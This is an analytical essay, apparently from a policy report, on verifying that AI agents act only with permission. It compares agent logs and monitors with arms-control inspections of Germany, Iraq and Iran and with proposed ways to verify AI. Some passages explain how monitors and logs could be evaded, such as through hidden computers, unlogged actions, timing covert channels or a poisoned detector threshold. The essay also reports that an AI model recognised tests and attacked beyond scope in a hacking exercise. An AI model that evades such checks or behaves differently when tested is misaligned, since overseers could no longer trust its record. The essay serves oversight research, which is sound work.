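Treating silence as permission is riskier. It protects applicants from an authority that stalls, as Rome did, and it is tolerable for a polling-place change because a court can still reverse it. But a company with AI agents could write thousands of applications with little effort and get most of them approved because the authority couldn't answer in time. For irreversible actions, if the authority misses the deadline, the request should go to a second authority that has a duty to answer. The dental practice's payment gate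 should stay fail-closed.

Voiding an unauthorized act works when the act exists mainly in legal or financial records. A bank could return an unauthorized payment, and a court could refuse to enforce a contract. Voiding can't undo a leak of patients' records, so preventing one requires a gate beforehand. The narrow question in Section 5 lawsuits would transfer better to AI agents. An auditor could check whether the agent took a gated action and whether the log holds a matching approval, without judging whether the action was harmful.

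Relaxing the consent requirement for good conduct suits operators better than agents. A company that has submitted every significant change for several years could earn lighter review, if someone also checks for changes it didn't submit. Developers replace a model within months, and its record doesn't carry over to its successor. Any emergency exception should also go to the operator, because a company can answer to a court afterwards, whereas an agent that can declare its own emergency could bypass its gate.

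Fines, voided acts and earned release work only if the bound party accepts the court's judgment. Calera defied the Department of Justice but restored the district once the case went to court. A state that runs agents for its own armed forces can ignore a foreign court. Other governments would then have only the kinds of pressure that made Kuwait keep its commitment but failed to save Austria.

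## How well were limits on states' weapons kept and checked?

States have also placed capability limits on one another's armies and weapons, and these have sometimes been hard to check. Germany secretly trained military pilots for years, and Iraq couldn't convince other governments that it had given up weapons it no longer had. This happened even though inspectors can count guns and weigh uranium, which makes such limits look easier to check than a duty to ask permission.

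Limits on states' weapons have failed in three ways, though people often blame poor inspection for all of them. Sometimes other states didn't see the breach, which is the only one of the three problems that more inspectors can help with. Sometimes they saw it but did nothing effective. And sometimes there was no breach, because the rule didn't cover what the state did or allowed it to withdraw.

### Germany's army of 100,000

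The Treaty of Versailles, which took effect in January 1920, cut the German army to 100,000 men and the navy to 15,000, and banned conscription, military aircraft, tanks, submarines and poison gas. Three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control supervised the cuts. Their members could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, and Germany had to supply documents and labor, according to the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*. Germany also paid for the inspections, which cost about 28.8 million gold marks in all.

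These were very broad rights, but the commissions had too few people to use them fully. The military commission had 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men, according to *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US government. The commissions also started late, because the treaty took nearly seven months to come into force after Germany signed it. In that time, hundreds of thousands of weapons passed to civilians. Germany claimed to have destroyed others with no inspector present. The Allies never obtained a reliable list of what Germany had owned at the armistice, so they could count the weapons they destroyed but could not work out how many remained.

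Inspectors also had to decide what counted as a weapon. One British general asked whether "war material" included a field kitchen. Nitrogen compounds could become fertilizer or gunpowder, and factories made sporting rifles and army rifles on nearly the same machines. Some German liaison officers delayed visits or did not turn up, and in 1922 crowds in two towns stoned the inspectors' vehicles.

Even so, by 1923 the commissions had destroyed more equipment than Germany had when the war began. They inspected nearly 7,000 factories, and by August 1921 they had confirmed that the army was down to 100,000 men.

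### What Germany hid

In February 1927, a month after the last inspectors left, General Wilhelm Heye told the German cabinet what the army had kept illegally. He listed about 350,000 rifles, 12,000 machine guns, 400 mine throwers and 675 artillery pieces. He also said the ammunition would last only one day of battle.

Germany moved other banned work abroad, beyond the inspectors' reach. From 1924, its army ran an airfield at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where it trained about 120 fighter pilots by 1933 and nearly 100 observers by 1930. Germany also had a tank school near Kazan and funded a poison-gas factory near Samara, which closed in 1925 after disputes with the Soviets. The navy supported a design office in the Netherlands, and submarines built in Spain and Finland became models for later U-boats.

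Some of this may have been lawful. Burns and Urquidi consider production abroad by private firms a legal way around the treaty, even if the German military subsidized it. Training active-duty officers as military pilots is harder to defend, since the treaty barred Germany's armed forces from having any air force.

Burns and Urquidi conclude from captured German documents that the inspectors missed many details but no significant evasion, though they warn that people who break treaties may not leave written records. Their conclusion seems too generous about the Soviet sites, because the military cooperation began by 1922 and became public only in 1926.

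### What the Allies knew

The Allies often had the evidence they needed but disagreed about what to do with it. France wanted to occupy more German territory until Germany complied, while Britain preferred negotiation. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923 over unpaid reparations, Germany stopped cooperating and inspections ceased for almost two years.

The Allies began a general inspection of Germany in September 1924 and made almost 800 visits in six weeks. The inspection led to a list of 13 violations, which they gave Germany in June 1925. They also refused to leave the northern Rhineland on the date set by the Treaty of Versailles. This pressure seems to have worked, as the Krupp company began demolishing its great gun-making plants that October. But Germany made little progress on the remaining violations after the Allies left the northern Rhineland in January 1926.

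The Allies still withdrew the last commission on January 31, 1927. Austen Chamberlain, Britain's foreign secretary, later told Parliament that the commissions' work had been "on the whole satisfactory and adequate" (Hansard's *Peace Treaties (Disarmament)*). Time's *Momentous Transition* reported that France's Marshal Foch had declared Germany fully compliant while knowing this was untrue, but it argued that Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe. In the Press Association's *Germany Broken*, Belgium's foreign minister admitted that a few more months of control might have helped, but he put more weight on the Locarno agreements of 1925, which guaranteed Germany's western borders.

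In the short run, they were right about the danger. The League of Nations took over supervision and never inspected anything, but Burns and Urquidi found no sign that Germany rearmed faster after 1927. Foreign military attachés kept watching, money was short, and many Germans supported disarmament. In 1931, the German army had ten operational tanks and 70 aircraft. Two years later, it had enough ammunition to fight Poland for 14 days.

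Germany broke the limit under Hitler, and other governments saw it happen. The army grew from about 102,000 men in April 1933 to 240,000 in late 1934. In 1933, France compiled a dossier on German rearmament and asked Britain to check it. Britain's War Office agreed with about 90% of it, but the Foreign Office feared that an accusation would wreck the disarmament conference under way in Geneva. In January 1934, the Foreign Office warned that taking the matter to the League would cause "a direct conflict between our two countries". France dropped the plan. In March 1935, Hitler publicly renounced the limits and announced an army of 36 divisions, about 550,000 men.

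John Simon, by then Britain's foreign secretary, said he was reluctant partly because Britain's information came from secret sources and couldn't be offered as proof. Official inspectors can publish what they find, which is a good reason to keep them even where spies are just as well informed.

France also misread accurate reports. In February 1934, Marshal Pétain put German forces at 840,000, several times the army's real size, because he counted Nazi paramilitaries as trained soldiers. When German troops entered the demilitarized Rhineland in 1936, the French didn't realize how much stronger their own army was.

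### Battleships after 1922

The founders of the League of Nations considered a permission rule for weapons in general. A 1919 draft of the League's Covenant said that once governments had adopted arms limits, none could exceed them "without the permission of the Executive Council". The British Admiralty wanted to replace "permission of" with "notice to", which would have let any country exceed its limit at will. President Woodrow Wilson refused. But League members never agreed on general limits, so no government needed permission to exceed one.

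The main naval powers instead signed a treaty with fixed caps in Washington in February 1922. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and the signatories agreed to stop building new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

| | Battleships and battlecruisers (total tons) | Aircraft carriers (total tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
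| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty had no inspectors. Governments told one another the size of each new ship, and naval attachés watched the shipyards. This was enough to reveal an extra battleship, which took years to build in the open. It was less reliable for checking a ship's weight, which observers on the quay couldn't measure.

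Cheating on weight was modest. Cruisers were limited to 10,000 tons each, but Italy's Zara class ships weighed about 11,500, and several Japanese cruisers were also too heavy. In 1936, one of the Italian ships, the *Gorizia*, needed repairs at Gibraltar, where the British worked out that it was over the limit but didn't press the matter.

The Washington treaty's gaps had a larger effect. It didn't limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, so the navies competed by building cruisers of the maximum permitted size. Britain, the United States and Japan closed this gap with another treaty in 1930. Germany hadn't signed the Washington treaty, so it wasn't bound by the 8-inch limit on cruiser guns. Under its own Versailles limits, it built three 10,000-ton "pocket battleships" with 11-inch guns.

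Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty legally. Any member could end the treaty from December 31, 1936, by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so in December 1934. In 1937, it started building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's maximum size. The notice period gave the other navies two years to prepare, which they would not have had if Japan had broken the limits in secret.

### Iraq after 1991

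After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq, which had been defeated, to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons program, and missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers. An embargo on Iraq's oil was to last until it complied. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear program, and a new body called UNSCOM inspected the rest.

UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, about 690 tonnes of chemical agents and 48 missiles. But for four years Iraq denied ever having a biological weapons program. The inspectors became suspicious partly because Iraq had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could use. In July 1995, Iraq admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin. In August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected to Jordan, it also admitted filling bombs and missile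 warheads with them.

Iraq then had to show that nothing was left. It had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and kept poor records. UNSCOM could account for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union because it knew the original number. UNSCOM had no independent total for the germs and chemicals made in Iraq, just as the Allies had none for German rifles.

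Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. Inspectors from a successor body returned in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the time the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. An American-led search concluded the next year that none had remained. The limit on Iraq's weapons had worked, but the inspectors couldn't prove it. Iraq had lied about its biological weapons for four years, so other governments had good reason to doubt its later denials, even when they were true.

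### Counting nuclear material

The IAEA checks civilian nuclear programs more systematically. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The safeguards are meant to detect in good time if a state diverts a significant quantity of this material, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

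The main method is material accounting, which works like a bank statement. A plant measures its stock at the start and end of a period and records everything that enters or leaves. The material unaccounted for is

M = B + R − S − E,

where B is the stock at the beginning, R the receipts, S the shipments and E the stock measured at the end. Suppose a plant begins with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 310 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If it measures only 104 kg, then M is 6 kg. Someone may have taken the missing plutonium, or it may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly wrong.

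Measurement error matters more at large plants. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, enough for several bombs. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which can show that nobody has opened a container since they last measured its contents.

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", as quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The amount includes an allowance for losses during manufacture. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reproduces the IAEA's values. The table also gives the timeliness goals, which set how soon the IAEA aims to detect a diversion and are shorter for material that a state could turn into a bomb more quickly.

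| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. A stock containing 75 kg of uranium-235 counts as one significant quantity at 19.9% enrichment and as three at 20%. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American advocacy group, has proposed cutting the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their current values. If the group is right that a bomb needs far less material, a state could divert enough for one while taking less than a significant quantity.

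### Sites that nobody declared

Nuclear material accounting can't detect material that a state doesn't declare. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the material Iraq had declared, while Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium elsewhere. In response, the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997.

A state that adopts the protocol declares much more of its nuclear industry, including activities that involve no bomb-ready material. The UK government's (2018) published version covers the location, status and production of uranium mines that supply states without nuclear weapons. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take swabs, which may reveal traces of enriched uranium. This makes a secret program harder to hide because the state must conceal the supply chain as well as the main plant. But the protocol is voluntary, so a state that plans to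 cheat can decline it.

### Permission to enrich or reprocess

The United States also limits what other countries may do with the reactors and nuclear fuel it supplies. American law generally requires an agreement setting these limits before the supply begins. The partner needs American approval to enrich the supplied uranium, reprocess the spent fuel to extract its plutonium, or pass the material to a third country. The approval requirement also covers plutonium produced in American-supplied reactors.

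The United States has applied this rule differently to different countries. Japan has had advance consent to reprocess at agreed plants since 1988. South Korea's 2015 agreement contains no such general consent, so the two governments have to discuss reprocessing in a joint commission. In 2009, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich or reprocess at all.

No technical gate stops a partner from reprocessing without approval, but the United States can withhold the next delivery of fuel or equipment. That gave it leverage in 1977, when the Carter administration objected to a new Japanese reprocessing plant at Tokai. Japan negotiated for months before it got permission to run the plant on a limited basis.

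Under broad grants of consent, Japan has accumulated more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, or over 5,000 significant quantities, most of it stored in Britain and France. It extracted that plutonium openly and, as far as anyone knows, lawfully. Consent rights also don't apply to uranium that a country mines or buys elsewhere and enriches in its own plants, as Iran has done.

### Iran in late 2026

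Material accounting can break down quickly, as it did in Iran. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on June 22. The IAEA then withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. It agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo that September but canceled the deal in November, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of an IAEA report. Another war began on February 28, 2026. In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, the Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported.

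The IAEA's last figure for Iran's most sensitive material is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, as of June 13, 2025. At the full 60%, the uranium-235 in it would come to

440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg,

or about 10.6 significant quantities. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that this is a historical figure and not a current inventory. Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how much survived the attacks or where it is. The agency has been unable to follow the stock for about 18 months, although its goal for such material is to detect a diversion within one.

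Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, but they had no access to Iran's other declared facilities. One of these is an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it the day before the first attack, and inspectors were due to visit the next day. They have never seen the plant and don't know its exact location.

In its report of November 13, 2026, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material. The finding reflects missing evidence and doesn't show that Iran is building a bomb. Iran, which denies wanting one, says inspections can't resume until the United States lifts its military threat, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Russia and China support Iran. On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement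 on its own, Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reported.

The four governments are right about the legal duty, and the IAEA's director general agrees. But Iran's complaint has some merit, since the attacks hit facilities it had declared to inspectors. A state that expects its declarations to help an enemy choose targets has less reason to make them. The IAEA has proposed a gradual return, but as of November 19 nobody had announced a date.

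### Unseen, unpunished or lawful

The table sorts the main cases by what went wrong.

| | Others didn't see it in time | Others saw it but didn't stop it | It was lawful, or arguably so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Pilot training at Lipetsk | The army's growth in 1933 and 1934 | Weapons design by private firms abroad |
| Washington treaty | The true weight of some cruisers | The *Gorizia*'s excess weight | The race in cruisers; Japan's exit |
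| Iraq | Enrichment before 1991; biological weapons until 1995 | | |
| Iran | Any diversion since June 2025 (unknown) | The refusal of access | Enrichment to 60%, since the NPT sets no ceiling |

To catch hidden breaches, inspectors need access to undeclared places and a reliable count from the start. Governments could settle penalties in advance to avoid disagreeing over how to respond to a known breach. The Allies had leverage over Germany while they occupied the Rhineland, but they gave it up before Germany had finished complying.

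Gaps and exits are harder to remove because states may refuse to sign without them. Japan might well have rejected a permanent limit in 1922, and even a temporary one restrained the most expensive ships for 14 years. A long notice period makes an exit less dangerous. Japan had to give two years' notice, but the NPT requires only three months, under a clause North Korea used to announce its withdrawal in 2003.

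A treaty on AI could cap the number of advanced chips in a country, and inspectors could count them much as attachés counted battleships. The inspectors would need a reliable starting total, which would be hard to establish for chips already sold. The cap also would not prevent an agent running on the permitted chips from acting without permission, just as the weight limit on cruisers did not prevent them from opening fire.

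## How could an outsider verify that an AI system did nothing without permission?

An outsider can check fairly easily that every action in an agent's log has a matching approval, but it is much harder to show that the agent did nothing outside the log. Suppose a health regulator wants to know whether the dental practice's agent has ever sent out patients' records without the manager's consent. The practice hands over a log of 4,000 messages, each with a signed approval. Software can check all the signatures in seconds, but the log would look the same if the agent had sent one more message from another account.

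Let A be the set of gated actions the agent took, L the set in the log, and P the set the manager approved. The rule requires

A ⊆ P.

A regulator can read the log to confirm that every logged action was permitted. She also needs to know that the system logged every action it took, and she can't establish that from the log alone.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, describes the same problem for states. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it has no comparable way to prove that it lacks one. The report suggests starting from what a state declares, looking for omissions, and using the fact that computing power is finite. If an operator has 10,000 AI chips and can account for the work of 9,700, at most 300 were free for anything else. That is reassuring if the rule concerns training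 the largest models, which takes thousands of chips, but 300 chips can run a great many agents. The calculation also fails if the operator has chips that the verifier doesn't know about.

### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

The regulator first needs to know that nobody has altered the log. The usual method is a hash chain. Each entry gets a hash, or code, computed from its own contents and the code of the entry before it:

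h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub>, m<sub>i</sub>),

where m<sub>i</sub> is the entry, h<sub>i</sub> its code and H the function that computes the codes. A toy function shows how this works. Multiply the previous code by 17, add the payment in dollars and keep the last three digits, starting from 100. In the last column, someone has changed the second payment from $1,200 to $120.

| Entry | Original calculation | Original code | Code after the change |
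|---|---|---|---|
| 1. $180 for gloves | 17 × 100 + 180 = 1,880 | 880 | 880 |
| 2. $1,200 for a compressor | 17 × 880 + 1,200 = 16,160 | 160 | 080 |
| 3. $95 for a courier | 17 × 160 + 95 = 2,815 | 815 | 455 |

The regulator only has to keep the last code. If she received 815 on Friday and the log she reads on Monday ends in 455, somebody has changed the log. The toy function is easy to get around, since changing $1,200 to $200 leaves the code at 160. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same code.

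The regulator must receive the codes as the practice creates them. Otherwise, the practice can change the second entry, recalculate the codes from that point on and hand over a consistent log. Even a perfect chain contains only what the software put into it. If the agent buys something with the card on file at a supplier's website, the log may have no entry for the purchase.

For payments, the regulator can avoid this problem by using a record that somebody else keeps. The bank's statement lists every payment from the account, whoever made it, so she can compare it with the approvals. A mail provider's records could serve the same purpose for email. Each record is complete for only one account, so she still has to find out which accounts, mailboxes and cards the agent could reach.

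### The weakest stage

If the operator might run an agent in secret, the outsider needs more evidence. She has to find out which computers exist, what software they run, what they send out, and whether each gated action was approved.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides the verification of large AI projects in a similar way. It stresses that a violator will pick the stage where inspectors are least likely to notice. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of cheating that involved altered software and 95% of cheating that involved missing approvals, but only 5% of cheating on a hidden computer. A careful violator would use the hidden computer, so inspectors would catch the cheating only about 5% of the time.

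A violator may not need to hide anything. The paper mentions a developer that openly declares a deployment and hopes nobody notices that it lacked a required approval. Someone therefore still has to match actions to approvals, even though this is the easiest stage.

### Which software ran

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about what it is or what software it is running. When the device starts, a built-in component computes a hash of the software. The inspector sends the device a fresh random number, which prevents the operator from replaying an old answer. The device signs both the number and the hash, using a private key that never leaves it. The inspector then compares the hash with that of the approved version.

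Attestation could let the dental practice prove that it was running the approved gate, not an altered copy, when it paid for the compressor. Attestation would not show whether the gate's rules were good or whether another computer had access to the bank account.

The RAND paper suggests extending the idea from software to results. AI chips would sign a certificate for each job, naming the model, code and data that produced the output. If a chip could start only with software that issues these certificates, its owner could not skip any, and the record of the chip's work would be complete. But the evidence would be only as reliable as the chip's security. The paper cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in technologies of this kind from Intel and its competitor AMD. A state's intelligence service might exploit such a flaw, though an ordinary owner probably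 would not.

### What left the building

Network monitoring can work even if the inspector doesn't trust the software on the computers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The device hashes everything that passes and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator has to store the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work produced it.

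A dishonest operator could hide a message in the timing of the data or in unused parts of its address labels. The device therefore evens out the timing and overwrites those parts with random numbers that the two sides generate together. The operator also gets a copy of the signal sent to the inspector, so it can confirm that the signal contains only hashes.

This design comes closer than attestation to a complete record of what a data center sent, whatever software it was running. It still depends on guards or cameras to check for extra cables or radios, and it doesn't cover undeclared data centers. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

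A data center's traffic is also an incomplete record of an agent's actions. If the dental practice's agent uses a model in a distant data center, an inspector there would see the proposal to pay $1,200 but not whether the manager approved it.

### What electricity reveals

Inspectors can also measure a chip from outside. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained a detection program only on examples of permitted work, which meant running a small language model or sitting idle. The program then had to flag anything different.

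On the test day, the chip ran hidden training in short bursts between permitted tasks. The program caught all 188 bursts that counted toward the score, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, the test used only one chip and a very small model, and the simulated cheating did not adapt to the detector.

The method can also fail if training contaminates the samples used to set its alarm threshold. Kimpson set the threshold using 340 five-second samples of permitted work. When he mixed in 18 samples of training, totaling 90 seconds, the program completely missed one form of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. A test with ordinary training would not have exposed the fault, because the program still detected ordinary training. An inspector would therefore have to watch the operator closely while recording the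 samples.

### Counting chips and visiting sites

A chip registry is meant to stop an operator from using computers the inspector doesn't know about. The most detailed proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), available on the website If Anyone Builds It. MIRI's researchers want to halt progress toward superintelligent AI because they think it would probably lead to human extinction.

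Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to move its larger groups of AI chips into declared sites and list them with a new international agency. The country would have to update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. This would apply to any group with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The rule is fail-closed, meaning that if the agency couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the country would have to switch it off.

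Sixteen chips are enough to run agents, so a registry with this threshold could support a rule about training but would leave many agents on unmonitored machines.

The agency could also demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site if a majority of its 15-member council agreed. The country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and the agency could make at most 20 such visits a year in any one country. A day's warning is more than enough time to delete a log or a program, which takes minutes. It matters much less when inspectors are looking for a hall full of chips, because they can watch the gates in the meantime.

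Ansari considers on-site inspection usable now, although it takes a lot of labor and can't be continuous. He cites a framework for auditing AI companies whose highest level combines short-notice visits, hardware checks and constant monitoring for deception. Its designers say this level is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

### People who know

Employees may reveal what the machines don't. A big project needs many people, and the RAND paper counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of n people who know about a violation reports it with probability w, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is

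1 − (1 − w)<sup>n</sup>.

With w at 1%, this is about 94% for 287 people and 5% for five people. Colleagues influence one another, so the true figures could be quite different, but having more people probably does raise the chance. Whistleblowers are therefore much more useful against a secret training run than against an agent's unauthorized email, which perhaps nobody saw. The paper predicts that this method will weaken as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

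Interviews can help even if nobody wants to talk, because people who are covering something up may contradict one another. To encourage voluntary reports, the MIRI draft would void any contract that forbids them, ban retaliation and oblige member countries to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. These protections are sensible, but they would be hardest to provide in an authoritarian state, where whistleblowers would need them most.

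### How likely must detection be?

An inspector doesn't have to catch every violation to deter them. If an operator gains b from a violation that nobody sees and loses c when someone catches it, and D is the probability of detection, a violation is worth

(1 − D)b − Dc

to it on average. This is negative, and the operator is better off complying, when

D > b / (b + c).

If an undetected violation gains the operator b = 10 and a detected one brings a penalty of c = 90, a detection probability just above 10% is enough to deter violations. If the penalty is only 10, the probability must exceed 50%. With no penalty, even certain detection gives the operator no reason to comply. Germany faced almost no penalty when it began to rearm under Hitler.

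Inspectors often check only a sample of the records. If they check a randomly chosen share f, and r of the records show a violation, then

D ≈ 1 − (1 − f)<sup>r</sup>.

The table gives the share of records they have to check for three levels of detection. The first two match the thresholds above.

| Violations in the records | 10% detection | 50% detection | 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 95% |
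| 10 | 1% | 7% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |

These figures assume that inspectors recognize every violation they read. If they recognize only half, they need to check twice as many records. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten violations, they would need to check about 52% of the records.

Sampling works best against violations that occur often. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. But if only one of a billion records is false, those checks have about a three-in-a-million chance of finding it. One message can leak every patient's file, so the dental practice's regulator should use software to match every record with an approval, and sample only for checks that require a person to read the message.

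Sampling can't detect an action that isn't in the records. If an agent commits ten violations and logs none of them, r and D are both zero, even if the regulator reads the whole log.

### The inspection game

The right amount of checking also depends on what each side expects the other to do. Game theorists study this as an inspection game. Suppose each month the regulator decides whether to visit the practice while the practice decides whether to break the rule. A visit lowers the regulator's payoff by 1 and always exposes a breach in time to prevent the harm. A missed breach lowers her payoff by 50. For the practice, b is 10 and c is 90, as before.

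Neither can settle on a fixed choice. If she visited every month, the practice would comply and her visits would be wasted. If she therefore stopped, the practice would start to cheat. In equilibrium, both choose at random. She visits with probability

p = b / (b + c) = 10%,

which makes the practice indifferent between cheating and complying. It cheats with probability

q = 1 / 50 = 2%,

which makes the cost of a visit equal to the average harm from staying away.

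In this model, a larger fine lets the regulator visit less often but doesn't reduce violations. If c rises from 90 to 190, she needs to visit in only 5% of months, but the practice still cheats in 2% of months, because the rate of cheating depends only on her costs.

She can do better by publicly committing in advance to visit in 11% of months, chosen by lot. The practice then does best to comply every month. The commitment has to be credible, because once the practice complies, she will be tempted to save money by skipping visits. To make it credible, a law could fix the number of visits, and both sides could watch the draw. The challenge inspections MIRI proposes can't replace these random visits, because they require a suspicion and a vote.

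### Secrets

An inspector who reads the practice's messages to check that nobody has leaked patients' records will see the records herself. Between states, the same conflict can prevent an agreement altogether, because the openness needed to prove compliance may also make a state less secure. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made this argument about weapons in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), and Harack and colleagues apply it to AI. For example, a full list of chip locations would help inspectors but could also serve as a list of military targets.

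The conflict is more severe when a check reveals more than compliance. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data center that both sides would build and guard together. Each country's own data centers would publish hashes of their work. If country X wanted to check country Y, Y would send the underlying data to the neutral center in encrypted form. The center would confirm that the data matched the hashes, run X's tests on them and release only the result, which would keep Y's models hidden from X and X's test questions hidden from Y.

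Y would still worry that the tests were designed to extract secrets. The RAND paper proposes limiting the output to very little information, such as "pass" or "fail". That seems adequate for a handful of tests, but thousands of well-chosen tests can reveal a lot even through one-word results, so the two sides would also have to limit the number of tests.

Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The practice could prove that all 4,000 entries behind its latest hash have valid approvals without showing the regulator any messages. These proofs usually take far more computing than the calculation they verify, so they are better suited to checking signatures than to re-running a large model. Like the neutral data center, they apply only to data that somebody recorded.

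### Why passing a test is not enough

Testing an agent thoroughly once and then trusting it would be much simpler, but this assumes that the tests resemble the later work and that the agent behaves the same way in both. Under those assumptions, if the agent commits no breach in n tests, a standard rule of thumb puts its true breach rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, that would be less than one breach in 1,000 tasks.

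Both assumptions are doubtful. GPT-6 Astra often suspected that AISI's hacking exercise was a simulation, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognizing tests. Suppose an agent commits a breach in 1% of its real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90% of tests. Its breach rate in tests will be 0.1%, one-tenth of the true rate. There is little evidence that current models behave well in tests as part of a plan to misbehave later. But suspicion makes a test result unreliable whether the agent behaves better or worse because of it, since the tester can't tell how large the effect was.

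Small changes to a system's instructions can also change its behavior. In AISI's follow-up test, adding one sentence about scope sharply reduced GPT-6 Astra's attacks. A certificate based on tests that included that sentence would be weak evidence of how the system behaves after an operator deletes it.

The RAND paper points out that a dishonest company could also recognize an inspector's questions by their wording or internet address and treat them differently, for example by answering with a safer model. Attestation could prevent that substitution by proving that the same model serves inspectors and customers, but the model could still behave differently toward the two groups.

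### Computation and actions

Most of the proposals from 2025 and 2026 concern how companies and states build AI systems. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that a brief by the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board defines AI verification in terms of how a system was trained, what it can do and whether its developer tested it properly.

The MIRI draft follows the same pattern. It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and sets a permission-gated limit below that, requiring the agency's prior approval for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. If the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, the run may go ahead, but the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the report behind the draft,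 estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the ban would stop anyone from training another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. The treaty also wouldn't stop an agent built on an existing model from sending emails without approval.

The next table compares the proposals by what they would check.

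| Proposal | What it would check | Use for a rule about agents' actions |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training runs, chips and research | Very little, though it would limit which models exist |
| The RAND paper | Models, data and code in projects that use thousands of chips | Chip certificates and network monitoring might also cover small deployments; power sensors and interviews probably would not |
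| Harack and colleagues | Rules about computation in data centers | Some, if the action is part of the recorded data |
| Cankaya and colleagues | Everything that enters or leaves a declared data center | Could reveal messages that an agent sent from that site without logging them |
| Kimpson | Whether a chip does undeclared work | Probably none, since a permitted email and a forbidden one need the same kind of computation |

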